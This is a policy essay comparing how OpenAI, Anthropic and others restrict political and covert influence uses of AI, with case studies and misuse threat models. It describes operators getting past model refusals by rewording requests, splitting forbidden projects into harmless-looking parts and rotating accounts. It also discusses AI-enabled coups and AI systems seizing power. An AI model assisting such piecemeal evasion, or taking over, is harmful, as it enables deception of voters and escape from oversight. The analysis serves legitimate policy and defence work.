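OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning narrowly, as producing or distributing "scaled" messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate may therefore use ChatGPT to draft a speech, summarise polls or think up slogans, but nobody may use it to mass-produce campaign emails, decide which voter gets which message, or run a campaign chatbot for the public.

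Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, does not ban campaigning, but it forbids fake people and news outlets, hidden sponsors, automated messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, and false information about candidates and parties. It also requires any chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is AI.

Suppose a political party puts a chatbot on its website, with its logo and a clear notice that the chatbot is AI. The chatbot accurately answers questions about the party's pension plan and asks visitors for their vote. OpenAI forbids this because it is a public campaign chatbot. Anthropic allows it because visitors know that they are talking to a machine and which party runs it. If the party removed its logo and presented the chatbot as a retired nurse, it would break both companies' rules.

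| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate drafts a speech to give in person | Allowed | Allowed |
| A party's labelled chatbot asks for votes | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A party emails different honest messages to pensioners and students | Forbidden, even if a person checks them | Allowed since November 2026 |
| A party runs invented "parents" who praise its school policy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
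| An army runs invented people abroad | Forbidden unless OpenAI grants an exception | Forbidden unless a government contract permits it |

OpenAI's rule depends only on the purpose of the content, so it applies to a volunteer as well as to a political party. But parties, candidates and outside groups are the customers most likely to want the content it forbids.

OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt. The ban also means its staff don't have to judge whether a party's claim about pensions, for example, is true. Even an honest party can mislead people by accident if its chatbot makes false claims, as Lin and colleagues' chatbots did.

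The drawback is that voters lose a potentially useful service, while the party can use another company's model. It is also hard for OpenAI to judge scale, because a request for one fundraising email looks the same whether the campaign sends it to ten people or a million.

Anthropic's approach lets honest parties use the technology, but somebody has to judge what counts as "false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts", a kind of decision platforms have tried hard to avoid. The duty to disclose AI probably does little harm to an honest party, because Gallegos and colleagues found that labelled policy messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones. For the same reason, disclosure doesn't protect voters from a persuasive but one-sided chatbot.

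The two approaches would also treat some earlier cases differently. The AI system that texted Wisconsin voters on behalf of Chris Taylor would break OpenAI's rule whatever it told them. Whether it broke Anthropic's rules would depend on its accuracy and on whether it disclosed that it was AI. OpenAI's ban on lobbying would cover AI-written letters to California's air regulator even if every resident had agreed to send one. Anthropic would allow such letters unless the organisers concealed who was paying for them.

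### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have mostly restricted deception. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy forbade undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive, but didn't forbid campaigning. Meta's 2024 policy for its downloadable Llama 3.1 models forbade disinformation, fake engagement and impersonation without consent. The January 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, was the loosest and mostly required users to obey the law and not harm people. Any of these policies may have changed since.

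For realistic fakes, the policies of companies whose models generate images and video matter more than Anthropic's, because Claude doesn't generate images. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which would cover most of the deepfakes of James Talarico. Google's wording gives campaigns more room, since a campaign could argue that a small label is enough disclosure. The same wording would apply to the Department of Homeland Security's use of Google's Veo, unless the department's contract says otherwise.

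OpenAI has also changed its image generator. The company's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes an October 20 update that makes the generator produce cartoons instead of photorealistic pictures when users request images of election interference or images that may discourage voting. This makes the fakes obvious, and no one has to decide whether the customer is a satirist or a party official. But the update covers only a narrow range of subjects. A fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe would not obviously qualify, though other rules might forbid it.

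### How the campaign rules changed

OpenAI's focus on scale isn't new. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on its developer forum, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the company's rules, telling The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools but that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". OpenAI revised its rules after the newspaper contacted it, specifying a ban on "generating high volumes of campaign materials".

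In January 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not let people build applications for campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools could be. It enforced the ban within days. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, had hired the start-up Delphi to build a chatbot that talked to voters in Phillips's voice. The chatbot told users that it was AI. After The Washington Post reported on the project, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, citing its bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent.

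If the rules had banned only deception, the super PAC could have argued that the chatbot's disclaimer kept it within them. A ban by one company also has limits. When the Post asked about OpenAI's rules, the super PAC said it had told Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The chatbot briefly ran without OpenAI's model before Delphi took it down.

The wording of OpenAI's ban has changed little recently. A copy of the *Usage policies* printed on October 3, 2025 already contained the current list, from campaigning to demobilisation. The larger change in 2026 was that governments now need OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses.

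Anthropic has moved much further. In 2024 its rules were stricter on paper than OpenAI's are now. They barred users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and Anthropic (2024) confirmed before that year's American election that this included soliciting votes and donations. Asking Claude for a single leaflet supporting a new bus lane could have broken the policy.

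Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended the blanket ban from September 15, 2025. The company explained that users had found the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept a ban on targeting voters, but *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns ended in November 2026, nine days after the midterms.

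Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that tailoring messages makes them only slightly more persuasive. Tailoring could still harm privacy, or let a party make different promises to different groups without the groups noticing.

The same revision gathered Anthropic's rules on covert campaigns into one section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company had seen state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Its rules already prohibited this but were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies to both political and commercial deception. It also covers building or selling the tools, so a contractor can break the policy by building software that manages fake accounts, even if it never writes a false post.

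### Persuasion as a risk of the model

Usage policies apply only once customers have access to a model. Some companies also have safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities the companies test for and what they will do if a model has them. If a framework covers persuasion, the company has to consider whether a model is too persuasive before any campaign or ministry can use it.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk because of persuasion. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

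There is a reasonable argument for this. The framework is meant for severe harms that OpenAI can measure, and it is hard to say how many points of opinion change would make a model too dangerous to release. The shifts in Lin and colleagues' American experiment fell well short of catastrophe. The harm also depends on who uses the model and how many people they reach, which a pre-release test cannot measure.

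Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. An ordinary attack ad would fall far below this threshold, which is more relevant to a government that could hold millions of private conversations with citizens during a crisis.

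To enforce a usage policy, a company has to notice misuse, and it may have agreed to give some government customers more freedom. Testing models for manipulation doesn't depend on catching the customer, but it helps only if the company delays or restricts a model that crosses the threshold.

### Exceptions for governments

In June 2024, Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons, censorship, malicious cyber operations and disinformation campaigns, so an agency still could not use Claude to run a network like PRISONBREAK.

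The current policy is less specific. It lets Anthropic agree to restrictions tailored to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that the contract and other safeguards adequately address the potential harms. The policy doesn't list any prohibitions that a contract must keep. Anthropic may still keep the ban on disinformation campaigns in every contract, but outsiders can't confirm this from the policy.

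OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Its national security principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. They don't explicitly rule out covert propaganda abroad. OpenAI's general ban on deceit and impersonation would normally forbid it, but an exception could lift that ban. There is no evidence that OpenAI has approved such a use.

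OpenAI justifies working with governments by arguing that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and respond to threats. Meta made a similar argument in November 2024, when it opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, although its usage policy banned military uses and espionage. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model without permission, so the ban had restrained law-abiding American agencies more than it restrained a rival.

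A dispute in early 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how a military uses its AI at all. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Tech Policy Press, the Pentagon wanted to be able to use AI for "any lawful purpose". When Anthropic refused to give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk to national security, which ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates to February 27. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* notes that this label is usually for companies from hostile countries. Anthropic sued, claiming the government was punishing it for ideological reasons.

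The Pentagon's position has some force because elected governments and courts make the law, and a private company that adds its own limits may end up deciding what an army can do. But a law written before these systems existed may permit things that legislators never considered. Tech Policy Press points out that the Pentagon's wording implies that domestic mass surveillance is sometimes legal. A supplier can also refuse to sell for a particular use without claiming authority over the government, which is free to buy from someone else.

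The government did so, and on the same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement barred use for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for high-stakes automated decisions, and that it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. OpenAI also criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of what the contract would prevent.

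None of the limits in this dispute concerned deception. That matters because American law restricts propaganda aimed at Americans much more than propaganda aimed at foreigners. A contract for "any lawful purpose" might therefore allow the automated personas that Special Operations Command has asked for, as long as the intended audience was abroad, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exceptions would not have allowed them.

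### Firms with paying clients

AI companies publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. Several of these customers were firms working for clients, which makes it hard to identify the institution behind an operation.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts run by STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv. STOIC had used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, mainly about the war in Gaza, and posted them under invented identities. Outside researchers had already described parts of the network that spring. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts and sent the firm a letter demanding that it stop. Only about 2,000 accounts followed the Instagram profiles.

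OpenAI and Meta named the contractor that ran the covert campaign, and journalists identified the likely client. In June 2024 The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign, which was aimed partly at American members of Congress, and had allocated about $2 million to it. The ministry denied involvement. If the Times was right, anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have blamed a private firm for a government's campaign.

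A year later OpenAI banned accounts linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing firm in the Philippines. The firm had used ChatGPT to analyse political discussions and write large numbers of short comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of English and Tagalog. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and appeared on Facebook and TikTok, where OpenAI found little genuine engagement with them. OpenAI did not identify a client, and Marcos's office may not have paid for the comments even though they benefited him.

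Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. In its own documents, the company advertised the platform as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". The platform managed about a thousand fake X accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, concentrating on race, religion and royalty. It also ran a fake news site, Malaysia Pulse, and produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician.

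One request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. BBS also pursued a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. Neither fact shows that the government was a client, since a firm might inflate a politician's views to demonstrate its product. Anthropic's internal detection systems found BBS's account, and Anthropic removed it. Anthropic saw no evidence that the campaign had spread among real users, and it couldn't verify the millions of views recorded on BBS's dashboards.

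Claude refused some of the firm's requests, including after it had identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. In 2026, Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, and two of the models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. The firm's case is a useful check on those results, because a model can do that well on individual requests and still help someone who divides a forbidden project into harmless-looking parts.

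### How Anthropic found the operations and how far they spread

The report covers nine influence operations. Anthropic rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far content spreads, from one (a single community on a single platform) to six. The table shows the operations with the clearest links to institutions or commercial influence work.

| Target or subject | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
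|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri | Internal detection | 2 |
| Audiences on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Investigations already under way | 2 |
| Kenya | An unidentified local operator | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | An operator linked to UAE officials | Internal investigation | 3 |
| Iranian and foreign audiences | People working for three Iranian state bodies | Internal investigation | 3 |
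| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking media coordinator | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research group | 4 |

Producing more content didn't guarantee an audience. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. The operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because it had an FM radio station. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. Governments often own broadcasters or can get their statements reported, so AI may help them more than it helps a firm whose websites attract little response.

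The scale can also miss influence on a small but important audience. The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake accounts and also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the UAE. Such testimony needs to persuade only a few diplomats. The report's overview describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but its account of the case says Anthropic can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

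The Kenyan case shows why companies need to share information. One operator used Claude to write batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous support for the energy minister, and used the same template to promote retail brands. Anthropic found the account after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban. Without that warning, the operator might have kept using Claude after losing access to OpenAI's platform.

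### What the companies can't see

Like the FTC's cases, these reports are a poor guide to how common such operations are. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they may not be typical. It can see what a customer asks Claude to write, but it depends on public sources and other companies to learn what happens to the material after it leaves Anthropic's system. The reports also leave out any operation that never triggers a warning.

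The choice of cases could also mislead readers about which governments use AI for covert campaigns. Anthropic didn't attribute any of the nine operations to the American government or an American party. That might mean they don't use Claude for covert campaigns, but they could also use other models, avoid detection or work under a contract that permits more. Most of the American campaign ads that researchers have counted wouldn't appear in such a report because their sponsors published them openly.

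An operator can also split the work among several AI companies. A man in Bangladesh who made fake news favourable to the Awami League, a party that had lost power, rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated about 1,500 image descriptions for his stories. Claude couldn't make the pictures, so he probably took the descriptions to another company's model. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid him.

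Open-weight models such as Llama, which users can run on their own computers, fall outside this kind of enforcement. Meta can ban disinformation in Llama's licence, but it can't see what a party or army generates with its own copy. Operators who switch to these models don't necessarily lose much persuasive power, as Hackenburg and colleagues showed with a small Llama model. If Anthropic and OpenAI get better at catching covert campaigns, their reports could show fewer cases simply because the most careful customers have moved to unmonitored models.

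## What institutional deployers change in a misuse threat model

AI companies can't look equally hard for every kind of misuse, so they have to decide which misusers to expect. A company that expects only criminals and hostile states may build safeguards that stop them but miss a political party's marketing firm or a ministry's press office.

### The parts of a threat model

Suppose hospital staff are about to strike, and someone wants a realistic fake video of the union's leader telling strikers to block ambulances. A threat model for this case has six parts.

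| Part | Question | Answer for the fake video |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who might try it? | An opponent of the strike |
| Aim | What do they want? | To turn the public against the union |
| Access | How would they get a suitable model? | Through an ordinary account, a government contract or a downloadable model |
| Added capability | What does AI make easier? | Producing the video in minutes, without actors |
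| Safeguard | What might stop or deter them? | The model refuses, or a platform removes the video |
| Remaining risk | How much harm is still likely? | Some viewers believe the video before anybody corrects it |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could quantify these parts. The developer estimates how much harm people would do without its AI assistant and how much they would do with it, allowing for the hours they would lose to safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

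The paper's example assumes that the actor is a novice or "lone wolf" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. This is reasonable for an illustration, and the paper leaves the choice of threat to the developer. But an institution would change the result. If safeguards add 40 hours of work, a lone amateur may give up, while a ministry can assign an employee to it for a week.

### Who appears in published threat models

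Researchers have known for years that parties and officials misuse AI. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Google DeepMind, classified 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The cases included party staff who made images of urban decay and consultants who invented favourable news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign. In another case, somebody altered photographs of detained Indian wrestlers to show them smiling, the reverse of what the White House did to Nekima Levy Armstrong.

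Manipulating opinion was the most common goal, at 27% of the 249 recorded uses of a tactic in Marchal and colleagues' table. They call this a share of cases, but one case can involve several uses. The tables give counts for tactics, goals and types of media but not for actors, so they don't show how many cases involved institutions.

Marchal and colleagues define misuse by what somebody does with AI and the harm it may cause, so individuals and organisations can both commit it. They also describe uses that break no terms of service but can still deceive, such as a candidate using AI to look more impressive without disclosing it.

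More recent work often assumes a narrower set of actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research, discusses deceptive content mainly under "risks from malicious use". Its examples are mostly scammers, blackmailers and people who make sexual images of others without consent. Its section on manipulation briefly mentions political actors who spread extremist views and companies that put sponsored content in chatbot conversations.

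This emphasis on malicious use is reasonable, since fraud and sexual deepfakes do serious harm. But a safety team looking for malice could overlook a press officer who fakes a picture and sincerely believes it serves a good cause.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, likewise puts large-scale disinformation under "Malicious Actors & Misuse". One comment it reproduces names foreign states, organised crime and competing corporations as the likely sources. That list omits domestic governments, such as a ministry that deceives its own citizens, and companies that aren't competitors.

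OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) similarly gives the company's aim as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from using AI to coerce critics or covertly interfere in democracies. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered one Russian and one Iranian campaign. In practice, its investigators look more widely, and have also banned STOIC, a firm based in Israel, and Comm&Sense, a firm based in the Philippines. OpenAI's stated aim therefore doesn't describe everyone it catches, but it may still influence whom its staff think to investigate.

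### One fake video, three actors

Suppose three actors want the strike video. An anonymous group would post it from new accounts, a marketing firm working secretly for the governing party would post it from the accounts of invented nurses, and the health ministry would post it on its official page.

| Safeguard | Anonymous group | Party's contractor | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | May deter people who want to stay unknown | Shows a real firm, but not its client | Confirms that the customer is a ministry |
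| Refusal | Applies in full | Applies in full | Applies unless a contract relaxes the rules |
| Account ban | Costs the group one account | Disrupts the firm's work for all its clients | Disrupts other public services, so the AI company may hesitate |
| Platform removal | Likely once the platform notices | Likely for the invented nurses, but not for the party's own page | Unlikely, judging by the arrest photograph |
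| Exposure | May show that the video is fake without revealing who made it | Damages the firm, while the party can deny involvement | Attaches to the ministry at once |
| Legal penalty | Requires finding the culprits | Reaches the firm more easily than the party | Has an obvious target, but one that may have immunity |

An identity check establishes who a customer is but not whether the customer will tell the truth. It may even help a deceptive ministry, because official status can qualify a customer for exceptions to the usage policy. Clymer and colleagues also list reports to law enforcement among their safeguards, but these are of little use if the customer works for the police.

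OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. But the same person also used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the operators had gone ahead with the campaign using other tools before OpenAI banned the account.

A contractor makes it harder to identify the institution responsible. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) attributes one covert campaign to people who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company serving a provincial government. Even a perfect identity check would have found only the company. Bans also have to be repeated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Comm&Sense apparently tried to return several times after losing its accounts.

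Exposure works better against institutions. Nobody needs to trace a video on a ministry's own page, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the difficulty of tracing content to its creator as a major problem for policymakers. Journalists can question the minister, a union can go to court and voters can remove the government. A contractor could also lose other clients if an AI company names it.

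How much this restrains a government depends on the country, because an institution's visibility is a safeguard only if somebody is able and willing to penalize it. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment techniques could serve censors, presents the argument that courts and constitutions prevent such abuses in liberal democracies, but notes that many countries lack comparable AI legislation. Even in the United States, the ban on government propaganda may not cover an openly published fake, and voters in Jungherr and colleagues' experiments barely punished parties for deception.

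Whether the ministry is the greater risk also depends on how often it tries. Suppose anonymous groups make 100 such videos a year, safeguards stop 80% of them, and the rest get 20,000 views each, for a total of 400,000 views a year. If the ministry's video has an 85% chance of getting through and would then get two million views, each attempt produces 1.7 million views on average. The ministry would then get as many views as all the anonymous groups together by trying about once every four years. These numbers are invented, but they show that to compare the risks, we need to know how much less often institutions deceive.

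### Whether institutions gain much from AI

The main argument for leaving institutions out of a threat model is that AI adds little to what they can already do. Some developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. A government with a film crew and a press office could have faked the strike video years ago.

The Chinese campaign partly supports this argument. OpenAI reported that the wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so AI hadn't removed the need for people. OpenAI also found that AI content didn't by itself determine an operation's reach. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and the popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more.

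AI gives an anonymous group a larger new ability than it gives a ministry, but it may do more harm when a ministry uses it, because the ministry already has an audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it.

Lower costs can also change how much an institution does. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI dramatically reducing the cost and labour of state surveillance. Propaganda has similar economics, though the work is different. A government that could once afford only one national campaign might now run a separate one in every district, as BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri planned to do in Malaysia's 222 constituencies.

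AI can make an institution's involvement easier or harder to deny. It can write fluent posts for people who don't exist, without some of the mistakes that used to expose fake accounts. But a customer who uses a commercial model leaves records with the company that runs it. OpenAI wrote that using AI at every step of a scheme to get remote jobs under false identities had probably made the operators more efficient but also increased their exposure. The same was true of the Chinese user's status reports. An institution that runs a model on its own computers avoids leaving these records with another company, and the Chinese campaign also used local models.

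AI's most important advantage for an institution may be that a covert campaign needs fewer willing people. Suppose each person who knows about the campaign has a 2% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of exposure that year is about 55% with 40 people and about 8% with four. The real difference could be greater, because an institution that needs only four people can choose the most loyal.

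Institutions can also reduce this risk without AI by deceiving their own workers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives apparently controlled through an invented person. Much of what the centre published was produced by local researchers rather than AI, and they seem to have worked in good faith. This works for jobs that look legitimate, but it is much harder to have somebody write posts as an imaginary nurse without making them suspicious.

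### From fewer accomplices to seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply the same reasoning to a far more serious danger, the illegitimate seizure of power. People who attempt this have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. If AI systems could do these jobs, a head of state or the leaders of an AI company might need hardly anyone else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly, and about a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

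A ministry that replaces 40 propagandists with four officials and a chatbot removes a little of the same protection, but there are good reasons not to treat this as a step towards a coup. Seizing power usually requires force and control of the state as well as fake videos, and none of the campaigns described so far came close to that. Opponents, courts and rival agencies can also use AI, which should make a takeover harder unless one group has much better systems than everyone else.

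A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. The attempt might therefore make it easier for the AI systems to seize power themselves. That risk could discourage a cautious plotter, but it would make a reckless one even more dangerous.

The comparison is still useful because if AI does work that employees might have refused to do, the model's own refusals matter more. The Chinese case shows the limits of those refusals. When one model refuses and others are available, the work continues, much as it would if a single employee resigned.

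### Changing the safeguards

AI companies could respond by basing their rules on what customers do instead of who they are. A company could refuse to help any customer, whether a private individual or a government ministry, invent witnesses or present a made-up event as real. Some usage policies already work this way for ordinary customers. Applying the same rule to governments would prevent customers from getting around it by passing an identity check.

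The main drawback of letting a company veto a government's content is that a private company would sometimes overrule an elected government. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the unaccountable power technology executives hold over political communities is a wrong in itself, even if they don't misuse it. By that reasoning, a company's veto over a ministry's video would be troubling even when it was wise.

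A company's refusal constrains a government much less than a law would if the government can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small number of models, mostly developed in the United States and China, underpin AI services in many sectors, so a small country may have no comparable alternative. Companies can limit this problem by keeping their rules for governments narrow. A ban on helping governments deceive their own populations would be a good start, since all six experts Byman and colleagues consulted rejected that practice.

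Armies would still need exceptions for lawful ruses, and companies could publish those exceptions. A notice could name the agency, the rule the contract relaxes and the date the permission ends, without describing any operation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes that emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a set period and that governments report publicly on their AI-enabled actions. An exception for deception could also expire automatically unless the company and the agency renewed it.

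Publication might give adversaries useful information or lead a government to choose a more discreet supplier. A general notice seems to pose little danger to operations. Every army tries to deceive its enemies, so adversaries would learn very little from a permission to mislead foreign soldiers. But the public would learn something important if the notice permitted addressing foreign civilians through invented people.

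The argument for independent audits is that a published exception wouldn't show whether an agency stayed within it. Outsiders can do some of this auditing without the agency's cooperation. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) used software that detects AI writing to analyze public documents from ten government-related sources. The signal was near zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the sources showed statistically significant signs of AI assistance. These signs don't establish deception, since an official can use AI to draft an accurate report, and the method can't detect altered photographs or covert accounts.

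A full audit therefore needs access to the agency's systems. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests independent boards with the power to revoke permissions. The main drawback is that more people would learn official secrets. A government might respond by admitting only auditors it trusted, and a friendly auditor's approval could reassure the public more than it should.

Auditors would also need a log of who requested each AI-made item, who approved it and which tool made it. The public version would have to leave out covert work, which would need a sealed version open to inspectors general, legislative committees and courts. In the case of the arrest photograph, the judge could have used such a log to find out who asked for the tears to be added.

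*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) also calls for updated record-keeping and review of agencies' AI, and says congressional oversight would need only a modest investment. It warns that agencies could use AI for propaganda if they control the systems that explain their proposals to the public. An agency could mislead Congress in the same way, so committees should receive the log itself rather than answers from a chatbot the agency runs.

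The main drawback of a log is that spies and political opponents would want to steal it. Recording only the items an agency publishes, instead of every request its staff make, would reduce the damage from a leak and protect employees' privacy. A committee led by the governing party might also never open the log. Giving minority members the right to inspect it would help, although some would use that right to look for embarrassing material instead of deception.
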